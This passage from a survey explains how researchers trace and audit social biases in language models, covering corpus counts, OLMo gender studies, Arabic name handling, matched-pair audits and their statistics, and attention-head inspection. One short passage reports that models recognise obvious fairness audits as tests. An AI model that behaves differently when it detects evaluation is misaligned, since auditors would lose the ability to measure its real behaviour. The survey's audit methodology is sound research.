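| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

One way to understand the effect is to treat decoding as inference from uncertain evidence:

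$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model is decoding a piece of text, and its imperfect reading of the letters favours the correct answer over a fluent wrong one by 20 to 1 (the numbers are invented). If both answers are equally likely as English, the correct one remains the favourite by 20 to 1. If the correct answer is an odd string of words that is 1,000 times less likely as English, the wrong one is favoured by 50 to 1. A model that decoded perfectly would rule out every wrong answer from the letters alone, however likely that answer was as English. The pull towards probable text should therefore shrink as a model gets better at the task, and it should be strongest where the model is unsure.

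OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, shows the same pattern at a higher level of accuracy. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right.

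It is less clear how much of the effect remains in current models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a paper on generating better prompts, cites earlier findings that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B do well at the familiar shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse at others. Its own prompts helped most at the unfamiliar shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap round from z to a. Part of the difficulty may therefore be a missing procedure that a prompt can supply. The models it names, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are from 2024 and early 2025, so their results may not hold for the systems of late 2026.

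Anyone repeating the test on a newer model needs to separate the effect of a rare task from the effect of a rare answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) does this by testing different shifts on both ordinary English words and random nonsense words, while the skill required stays the same. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) removes the correct answer. Its prompts to Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 contain random letters, so all 26 possible shifts fit equally well, and any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model rather than the message.

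The same pull could become a social bias. Suppose a tool that copies names from scanned forms sometimes changes a rare surname to a common one. If rare surnames are concentrated in certain communities, the errors will be too. The cipher studies didn't test this, but an auditor easily could by using matched forms that differ only in the surname.

### Counting associations in a corpus

Tracing a bias to the training text usually begins with counting which words occur together. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a gender $g$ and an occupation $o$,

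$$\mathrm{PMI}(g,o) = \log_2 \frac{P(g,o)}{P(g)\,P(o)} = \log_2 \frac{P(g \mid o)}{P(g)}$$

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences with a gendered word, and the word is female in 400,000 of them. Of the 5,000 that also contain "nurse", 4,000 have a female word. The association is $\log_2(0.8/0.4) = 1$ bit, so female words are twice as common around "nurse" as in general. For male words it is $\log_2(0.2/0.6)$, or about −1.6 bits. A score of 0 means no association.

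Unlike the simpler ratio from Hellström and colleagues, PMI gives a neutral word a score of 0 even in a corpus that mentions men more often than women. But PMI also hides that overall imbalance, so an auditor should report $P(g)$ as well. Small counts can also inflate PMI. An occupation that appears in only two gendered sentences, both female, would score 1.3 bits in the corpus above, more than "nurse".

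Counts of words are not counts of meanings, either. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, searched sentences from over 3 million English web documents for 97 keywords that can describe people, such as "Asian" and "blind". Many matches had nothing to do with people, as in "Asian cuisine" or "blind date". They trained a classifier to discard these, then scored each remaining word $w$ by its frequency in sentences about a group $a$, divided by its average frequency over comparable groups. (The logarithm of this score is close to PMI, with an average over groups in place of the overall frequency.)

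The results were still hard to interpret. The words most associated with "Arab" were mostly proper nouns such as "Palestinian" and "Lebanon", which are weak evidence of stereotypes. "Supremacist" was associated with "white", but a sentence can contain both words without insulting anyone. A second classifier therefore labelled whether each sentence described the group positively, negatively or neutrally. Using these labels, Udagawa and colleagues found that words such as "terrorist" and "bomb" were negative associations with "Arab", and "generosity" was a positive one. Both classifiers learned from another language model's judgements, so the results may reflect some of that model's biases.

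### From Dolma to OLMo

Comparing these counts with a model's behavior requires a model whose training text is public. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are among the few that qualify. The first, OLMo 7B, was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from a corpus called Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 Dolma documents per occupation and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%.

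They then had three versions of the model write about each occupation: the base model, a version given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example instructions, and an Instruct version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. With 23 prompts, four sampling methods and 50 responses each, they generated over 3 million texts. The score in the table is the distance between the share of female words and an even split, averaged over occupations. It ranges from 0, when men and women are equally common, to 0.5, when only one gender appears.

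| Sector | Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model reproduced the corpus's bias and exaggerated it. Its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.35, mostly because it mentioned women even less often than Dolma does. The choice of prompt and sampling method explained less than 3% of the variation.

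The Instruct model and Dolma have the same average score, 0.25, but their imbalances are very different. The score measures the size of an imbalance and not its direction, and the Instruct model over-represented women in most occupations. Healthcare support, which was almost even in both Dolma and the base model, became strongly female. Manual jobs gained the fewest women. Post-training raised the number of women in nearly every occupation but left much of the difference between "men's jobs" and "women's jobs" in place.

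Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. The SFT examples were 61% male, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the accepted answers had a gender imbalance of 12.8% and the rejected ones 20.4%. Training on such pairs moves a model towards the accepted answers and away from the rejected ones, so it could learn to mention women more often even from data in which men are the majority. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model without those pairs.

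The measurement has some weaknesses. The count excluded texts with no gendered words, so if a model switched from "he" to "they", those texts would be left out instead of counted as more neutral. The base model completed unfinished sentences while the tuned versions answered questions, which may account for part of the difference between them. The match between Dolma and the base model also doesn't prove that these particular sentences taught the model its associations, because any large English corpus would probably show more male engineers than male nurses.

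### Cultural defaults in Arabic and English

Language models working in Arabic often handle Western names and places better than Arab ones. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that a lack of training text about the Arab world can't fully explain this. They assembled 58,086 names of people, towns, dishes, sports clubs and similar things, each in both Arabic and English, and inserted samples into parallel sentences in the two languages. The models had to extract the name from the text. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, in percent.

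| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Beverages | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The gap for locations is 15 percentage points in Arabic and about 1 in English. The gap does not always favor Western items, since the model did better on Arab beverages than on Western ones. A separate test used sentences with a blank that only an Arab name could sensibly fill, and counted how often a model gave a Western name more probability. Models also made this error less often in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, though they had difficulty with food and drink in both languages.

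The developers of these models don't publish their training text, so Naous and Xu counted how often each name occurs in mC4, a public web corpus, instead. Accuracy was low for some names with fewer than ten occurrences, highest for names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000, and lower again for names with over a million. The drop for the most common names was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

Many of the very frequent names turned out to be ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", and a model that found the dish in an English sentence missed it in the Arabic version. To test this more systematically, they took the 100 most frequently mentioned places in each Arab country and looked them up in a dictionary. The largest models identified barely 70% of the places whose names had another meaning, while most models identified nearly 90% of the others. Western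 names mostly escape the problem because they enter Arabic as transliterations with no second meaning. (There are exceptions: "Yvonne" can come out spelled like "iPhone".)

Farsi, Urdu and several other languages also use Arabic letters, which adds to the confusion. For example, the name of one Moroccan town is also the Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy tended to be lower for names that were more common in the text of these other languages. Personal names were less affected, possibly because people in countries where these languages are spoken use many of the same ones.

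Tokenization probably makes the problem worse. Tokenizers usually merge frequent letter sequences into single tokens, so when a town's name is also a common adjective, both meanings share one token. They therefore start with the same vector, and the model has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart. Models did worst on single-token names, especially ambiguous ones. The effect was clearest in ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with a large vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies performed best.

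These causes are difficult to separate because the most frequent words are also the most likely to be ambiguous and to have their own token. Models with different vocabularies differ in many other ways, and Naous and Xu did not retrain one with a different tokenizer. Still, their results suggest that corpus counts can mislead. If a town's name is also a common adjective, it may have millions of apparent mentions, and an auditor who counted them would overestimate how much of the training text was about the town.

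### Sentence structure as a false cue

Some learned regularities have nothing to do with people or cultures. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies cases where a model treats a sentence's syntactic template, its sequence of parts of speech, as a sign of its subject area. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template, and a model tested in the paper answered "France" to both.

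A cue is spurious in their sense if a template is much more common in one subject area than in the training data as a whole. To see whether models learn such cues, they built a dataset of 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own template. Facts about a place's country had one structure, for instance, and facts about a work's genre had another. The wording stayed neutral, along the lines of "X has an association with Y", so that only the structure gave the subject away. After fine-tuning three sizes of OLMo 2 on this data, they tested the same pairs, such as Paris and France, in their usual template and in one from another subject area. These are the accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

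| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Changing the template cut accuracy by more than half, which wouldn't have happened if the model had only memorised that Paris goes with France. Replacing key words with their opposites made no difference as long as the structure stayed the same. But the model mostly failed when random words filled that structure, so the nonsense question about Paris seems to be an extreme case. The smaller models showed similar drops when the template changed, except that they lost less on paraphrases.

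The experiment shows that models can learn this cue when the data tie structure to subject perfectly. The link is less consistent in ordinary text, so Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from Flan, a public collection of training instructions with fixed templates. On judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 with synonyms in the expected template and 0.48 in templates from other tasks. GPT-4o's results on this task also suggested reliance on structure. On judging whether one sentence implies another, OLMo 2 dropped from 0.61 to 0.46, but Llama 4 Maverick only dropped from 0.84 to 0.81. On the tweet task, some of Llama 4's scores rose and others fell. Its scores in the expected template are all multiples of a sixth and its other scores are multiples of a ninth, so they may be based on very few test items.

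If swapping one word doesn't change a model's answer, the cause could be the model's reliance on sentence structure or the architecture's low-sensitivity bias. Rewriting the sentence with a different structure but the same meaning helps an auditor tell the two apart, because a model that relies on structure should then change its answer. This reliance could also be unfair to people who write in a second language or a regional dialect, who may use structures that are rare in the training data for their topic and get worse answers as a result. Shaib and colleagues did not test this.

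### Changing the data and retraining

Counting and comparing can show that a corpus and a model share a pattern, but to find out whether the corpus caused the model's pattern, researchers have to change the corpus and train again. Many don't because of the cost. When Udagawa and colleagues removed most of the negative sentences about each group from their sample, the probability of "supremacist" in sentences about white people fell to 19% of its earlier value. But they did not train a model on the filtered sample, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

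In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used very small models to make retraining practical. Pretraining the original BERT takes over 500 hours of GPU time, while their BERT-like model, which learns from 100 million words, takes about 30. Male terms are twice as common as female ones in their corpus (2.07% against 1.03% of the text). For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which balanced the corpus and made it about 59% larger.

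Balancing the genders in a training corpus can also repeat a lot of text, so researchers compared a model trained on a balanced corpus with a control trained on a corpus with an equal number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Both models lost some language ability at first. The balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, measured by how often the model preferred stereotypical sentences in two benchmarks, and this result held across four random seeds. The control reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction seems to come from the balance rather than the repetition.

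Trhlik and colleagues used the same approach for toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus. Deleting them significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences harmed performance by the same amount without reducing bias as much. When they had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases into the corpus, a concern for anyone who cleans training data with another language model.

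The small models reacted very similarly to BERT across a range of debiasing methods, so they are useful for trying out ideas. But they fill in hidden words and can't hold a conversation or write a story. The bias score also averages over several kinds of stereotype, so it doesn't show what happened to a specific association, such as the one between nurses and women. Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming any promising result on larger models.

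### Why a model is not a copy of its corpus

A retraining experiment can show that changing the data changes the model, but the size and even the direction of a bias can still differ from what we would expect from the counts. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) give an example from OLMo 3 7B, a much newer member of the OLMo family, in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had the model write short stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender, and another model then classified each character's gender. They did this with the base model and again after each of three later training stages: SFT, preference training (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers (RLVR).

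In a preliminary test, the base model made characters women more often than US labour-force figures would suggest for nearly all of 84 occupations. Post-training increased this tendency. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. For an occupation where the base model wrote about women half the time, this would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76% respectively. The exceptions were the most male-dominated jobs, such as carpenter, where characters remained overwhelmingly male.

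The model could have copied these proportions from the SFT data only if women were far more common there than men. Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male words in roughly 2.1 million training examples, a female surplus of 7.7%. Sentences that mention the 15 occupations mostly skew male. Neither count can explain why the odds more than doubled.

Overall counts may be the wrong measure, because a prompt for a story about an invented worker draws mainly on what the model learned from similar stories. If the SFT data contained a few thousand such stories and most were about women, they could shape the model's behaviour while contributing only a small share of the 4.6 million gendered words. An auditor could check this by counting gendered words only in documents that resemble the use being tested. The preference data might also have rewarded less stereotypical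 answers, as Thaler and colleagues suggested for the older model. Both explanations are speculative, and explaining the base model's surplus of women would require a separate search of the pretraining text.

Part of the increase may not come from training. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received an unfinished first-person text to continue, while the later versions received a direct request. This change in prompts coincides with the largest increase, between the base model and SFT. The three later versions had the same prompts, but the confidence intervals for their odds overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after SFT and 2.14 to 4.62 after RLVR), so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than it looks. The researchers also chose some of the 15 occupations because the base model tended to make those workers female.

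In a second set of stories, the prompt stated the gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories for each prompt differed from one another in content. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied and changed those about women much less, which left the stories about women less varied by about half a standard deviation. This reversal did not appear when the model picked the gender itself.

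## Measuring a suspected bias from the model's outputs

An auditor who wants to find the source of a bias inside a model must first measure the bias in its outputs. Without that measurement, the auditor can't know whether there is a bias to locate, or whether an intervention such as switching off an attention head has reduced it. The basic test is to change a name in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But models also change their answers for many reasons unrelated to the name, and most of the work is ruling those out.

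### Building matched pairs

The test needs a specific harm and specific groups. For example, an auditor can test the claim "the model recommends strong opioids less often for Black patients than for White patients with the same symptoms", but "the model is racist" is too vague to test. Writing the claim down before collecting any answers stops the auditor from searching through dozens of comparisons and reporting the largest difference.

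The next step is to build the matched pairs. Economists used such pairs to test human employers long before anyone used them to test language models. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

Prompts meant to vary only the attribute under test can easily differ in other ways too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check of 9,450 prompts, sorted into 1,890 groups within which the prompts should have differed only by race. After the race words were removed and "a" and "an" were corrected, the prompts had identical wording in only 161 groups (8.5%).

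The sample can also be unbalanced even when each pair is sound. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found this problem in one part of their own hiring audit. Their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, so rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. On applications that both groups shared, the effect of the wording was 0.01 points.

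Auditors must also choose how to signal the group. A name may suggest social class as well as race, while an explicit label may make a model more careful. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues for the same group are not interchangeable. Even two names for the same group can give different results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two White male names, with an average gap of 0.13 points (on a scale from 0 to 10) against "Greg Baker" and 0.01 against "Todd Walsh".

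It helps to include a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified candidate's CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none. An audit that only compared men's and women's names could have missed this.

### Two scores and what they leave out

WinoBias and StereoSet are two widely used sets of test sentences. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, scores both from the probabilities a model gives to the words that differ within a pair. For a model that reads left to right, the score of a text $x$ is

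$$p(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $D$ is the set of positions that differ. If only one word differs, $p(x)$ is simply the probability of that word given everything before it.

Each WinoBias sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The original test compares how accurately a system identifies the right person when the answer fits a gender stereotype and when it doesn't. Jahan instead swaps the pronouns to make 1,584 pairs. If there are $N$ pairs, and $d_i$ is the difference between the scores of the two versions in pair $i$, the WinoBias gap is

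$$\mathrm{Gap} = 100 \times \frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_N|}{N}$$

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3 in a sentence about a doctor, and the reverse in a sentence about a nurse. The absolute difference between the two pronouns is 30 percentage points in each sentence. A second model that gives "he" 0.6 and "she" 0.3 in both sentences has the same absolute difference, although its preference for "he" doesn't change with occupation. An auditor interested in stereotypes should therefore also report the signed difference for each occupation, which shows which pronoun the model favors.

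GPT-2 reads left to right, so in "The engineer thanked the nurse because she had helped", it assigns a probability to "she" before it reaches "had helped", which suggests who "she" is. The gap in a model like this may therefore not involve working out who the pronoun refers to. Jahan reports a gap of 46 for BERT and 15 for GPT-2. BERT sees the words on both sides of the pronoun, while GPT-2 has to spread its probability over every word that might come next, so these figures don't show that BERT is three times as biased.

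StereoSet pairs a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype:

$$\mathrm{SS} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[p(\mathrm{stereo}^{(i)}) > p(\mathrm{anti}^{(i)})\right]$$

A score of 50 means no overall preference. On 2,106 pairs, BERT scored 54.8 and GPT-2 scored 60.2. With that many pairs, chance alone would rarely move the score more than about 2 points from 50. But the score doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a preference of 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one of 0.99 to 0.01. A model with strong stereotypes about one group and equally strong opposite preferences about another could score 50. And if the stereotypical word is more common in English, a model may prefer it for that reason alone.

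### Whether the score measures bias

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is named after. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined this in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks. They found that benchmarks made of contrasting sentences often don't make clear what they measure, and that some pairs contain no meaningful stereotype. A pair contrasting "Norwegians love fish" with "Norwegians love cheese" would count towards a stereotype score, but neither answer seems likely to harm anyone. Jahan cites these concerns after finding that the StereoSet score moved in inconsistent directions when the WinoBias gap fell.

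Many newer audits measure behaviour closer to actual use. Some have the model make a decision about a person, such as whether to interview them. Others analyse longer texts, such as the stories about workers that Gadhia and colleagues collected from OLMo 3. Longer texts are harder to score. When the researchers stated a character's gender in the prompt, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns, so counting "he" and "she" would have missed them. Their classifier recovered the stated gender in 90.5% of cases.

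In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted names of real entities into synthetic texts, checked that the results matched patterns in natural text, and collected 1.9 billion data points. In their audit, instruction tuning reduced bias, but larger models showed more bias.

### Prompts, answer order and unusable answers

The prompt must leave room for a bias to appear. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating, and two of their four models returned that number every time. A copied number can't show a bias, so they removed the ratings from the main study. Answers near a ceiling can also hide a bias. In their second study, 9 of 17 model configurations offered the White male reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often.

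The auditor must also randomise or rotate the order of options because of position bias. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged their rankings so that each race appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, though the data can't establish that the position effect is really larger. If the White candidate had always been listed first, the position effect would have looked like a racial effect.

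An audit also needs a rule, set in advance, for counting refusals and unreadable answers. Suppose a model assesses 100 White and 100 Black applicants. It shortlists 50 White applicants and rejects 50, but shortlists 45 Black applicants, rejects 45 and refuses to answer about 10. Dropping the refusals gives both groups a shortlisting rate of 50%. Counting every applicant gives 50% for White applicants and 45% for Black applicants. Leaving refusals out of the denominator can later make switching off an attention head wrongly appear to remove the bias. The safest approach is to report refusals as a separate outcome for each group.

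Young and Matthews received 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, most of them from a reasoning model that reached its 6,000-token limit before finishing an answer. They shuffled the failures among the patient identities to see what chance would produce, and found no sign that failures depended on identity. With so few failures, however, they could only have detected a large imbalance.

### Testing for chance

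A model may give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. When the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17% of repeated runs. When the patient's identity also changed between runs, the rate rose only to 19%, so an auditor who attributed the full 19% to identity would be counting mostly noise.

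The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose an auditor asks for a yes or no on 200 matched pairs and the answer changes with the name in 12 of them. Ten favour the White name and two favour the Black name. The 188 pairs with matching answers contain no information about direction, so the test ignores them. If the name had no effect, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is

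$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = 2 \times \frac{66+12+1}{4096} \approx 0.039$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a split of 9 to 3 would give 0.146. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the bias. With 200 pairs, the gap is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. If the same 12 changes came from 20,000 pairs, the p-value would still be 0.039, but the gap would be 0.04 percentage points.

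Gao and colleagues use an approximation suited to larger counts, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of changes in each direction:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For 10 and 2 this gives 4.08 and a p-value of 0.043, close to the exact answer.

Both versions assume that the pairs are independent. Twelve changes from three job adverts are weaker evidence than twelve from twelve different adverts. Young and Matthews therefore average the results within each medical case before testing. With their six original cases, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/64, or 0.031, however many times they run the model, so they rely mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

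Testing many groups makes false positives more likely, since about one in 20 tests will give a p-value below 0.05 when there is no effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With seven tests, the threshold drops to about 0.007, and the p-value of 0.039 is no longer significant.

To show that a model treats groups equally, the auditor has to choose the largest difference that would be harmless and show that the data rule out anything bigger. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. It also helps to plant a known bias and check how accurately the audit measures it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added an artificial gap of 0.50 to their triage rankings, they measured 0.48. They measured a planted gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero.

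### What recent audits found

Three audits from 2026 cover hiring, lending and medicine.

| Audit | Decisions | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Screening CVs | 14 models, 24,024 Black–White pairs each | White names favoured by 2.12 percentage points in GPT-3.5; newer models range from no clear gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending, medical triage | 5 models, 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
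| Young and Matthews | Treating pain | 17 models, 58,080 responses | None of 1,386 comparisons significant after correction across the whole second study |

The gap in GPT-3.5 is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large US employers. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but they did not test this explanation. GPT-3.5 is also the only model from 2023 in their sample.

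Their totals also hide how often the decision changed with the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in 15% of pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out. Individual names may have mattered, or the model may have been unstable. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which they say makes answers deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran caution that it doesn't guarantee this. Averages can also hide opposite effects on subgroups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit of over 360,000 CVs in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

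Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 points against Black applicants to 0.2 in their favour. Ratings in hiring and lending favoured Black applicants by less than 0.05 points out of five. The audit used only 12 base profiles per field, compared with more than 6,000 job adverts in Gao and colleagues' study, so it may have contained fewer borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. Its rankings in lending and triage were also too imprecise to rule out gaps as large as those found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

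In the pain study, six differences remained significant when Young and Matthews corrected for multiple comparisons within each model rather than across the whole study. In all six, the models gave Black patients higher pain ratings or more opioids than White men. On the 50 cases, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point, but not differences of 10 percentage points or more in some opioid decisions. The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

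These audits give little support to the assumption that current models discriminate in the same direction as people do. An auditor should use two-sided tests and repeat them for each model and setting.

### Measuring associations when a model refuses

Decision tests don't work well when a model refuses to answer. In *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be…* (AAAI 2026), Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues present an audit framework that avoids this problem by reading probabilities instead of answers. They hide the group that a hateful or stereotyped sentence refers to, then measure how much the remaining descriptive words raise the probability of each candidate group.

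Shapley values divide the change in probability among the words. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the probability over all the orders in which the words could be added. For example, a sentence might have two descriptive words, and the probability of a group might be 0.10 with both words hidden, 0.20 with only the first visible, 0.14 with only the second, and 0.40 with both. The first word adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.26 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.18. The second word's value is 0.12.

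The framework then averages these values for each group $g$. Since Shapley values always add up to the total change, the average has a simpler form:

$$a(g) = \frac{f_g(\text{all words}) - f_g(\text{no words})}{|D|}, \qquad \alpha(g) = \frac{e^{a(g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{a(g')}}$$

where $f_g$ is the group's probability and $|D|$ is the number of descriptive words. In the example, $a(g)$ is 0.15. Dutta and colleagues average $\alpha(g)$ over many sentences and measure how far the result is from an equal share for every group. The second formula compresses differences heavily. If one of ten groups has 0.15 and the others have 0, its share is 11.4% instead of 10%. The ranking of groups is therefore easier to interpret than the size of the scores.

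They applied this to 1,000 sentences and five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all from 2023 or 2024. Jews were among the three highest-scoring groups in four of the five models. Gemma 2 refused to fill in the hidden group when asked directly, but it showed stronger antisemitic and Islamophobic associations than the original Gemma.

The framework counts any departure from equal shares as bias, which is questionable. A model that has learned that "control the world" is an antisemitic conspiracy theory will associate the phrase with Jews, even if its outputs never endorse the claim. In Dutta and colleagues' own demonstration, the word "Holocaust" raises the score for Jews, as it should. So the method finds associations, and the auditor still has to test whether they affect how the model treats people. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, so it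 is unsuitable for many commercial systems.

### What output tests cannot show

An output test covers only the inputs the auditor tried. A hiring audit based on names doesn't show how the model treats applicants who write in a dialect, or whose CVs mention a disability. A large sample doesn't fix this if every prompt uses the same few templates.

Post-training can make this problem worse. A model trained to answer evenly may learn to do so only for questions that resemble familiar bias tests. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models which looked unbiased on existing benchmarks showed biases in tests adapted from psychology. Current models also recognise obvious audits. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models sets of identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these sets as tests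 of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of sets in which the applications also differed in quality.

A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding a bias. The models ranked all the identical applications equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. The disguised rankings showed no significant racial gap, nor did Young and Matthews' tests that signalled race only through names. These are the right kinds of test, but they cover only the disguises the researchers thought of. A study of mortgage decisions also found that a model's outputs can be fair while its internals remain biased.

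## Reading what attention heads attend to

After measuring a bias in the outputs, an auditor can look for the parts of the model that produce it. Attention heads are a convenient place to start because each one produces a grid of weights that a person can inspect directly. If a model tends to write "she" after a sentence about a nurse, the auditor can check which heads give "nurse" a large weight. But a large weight can be much weaker evidence than it seems, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's answers at all.

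### BertViz and the nurse

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that displays attention weights in three views. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, so that a user can spot unusual patterns quickly. The attention-head view enlarges one or more heads and draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. The neuron view shows the steps in calculating one selected token's attention weights: the query, the keys, their entry-by-entry products, the dot products and the final weights.

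The neuron view can suggest why a head attends where it does. In one GPT-2 head, the attention weights fell steadily with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the words seemed to matter little, and a few entries of the vectors produced most of the decline. If this head gave a large weight to a nearby "nurse", distance could explain the weight without any reference to gender.

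Vig also used the tool to look for bias in the small version of GPT-2. Vig gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". After "She", the model wrote a reply that made sense coming from the nurse. After "He", it wrote that he asked her about a heart attack, so "he" was the doctor. In one head, which seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig suggests that the model may encode gender bias and that this head is a potential source of it.

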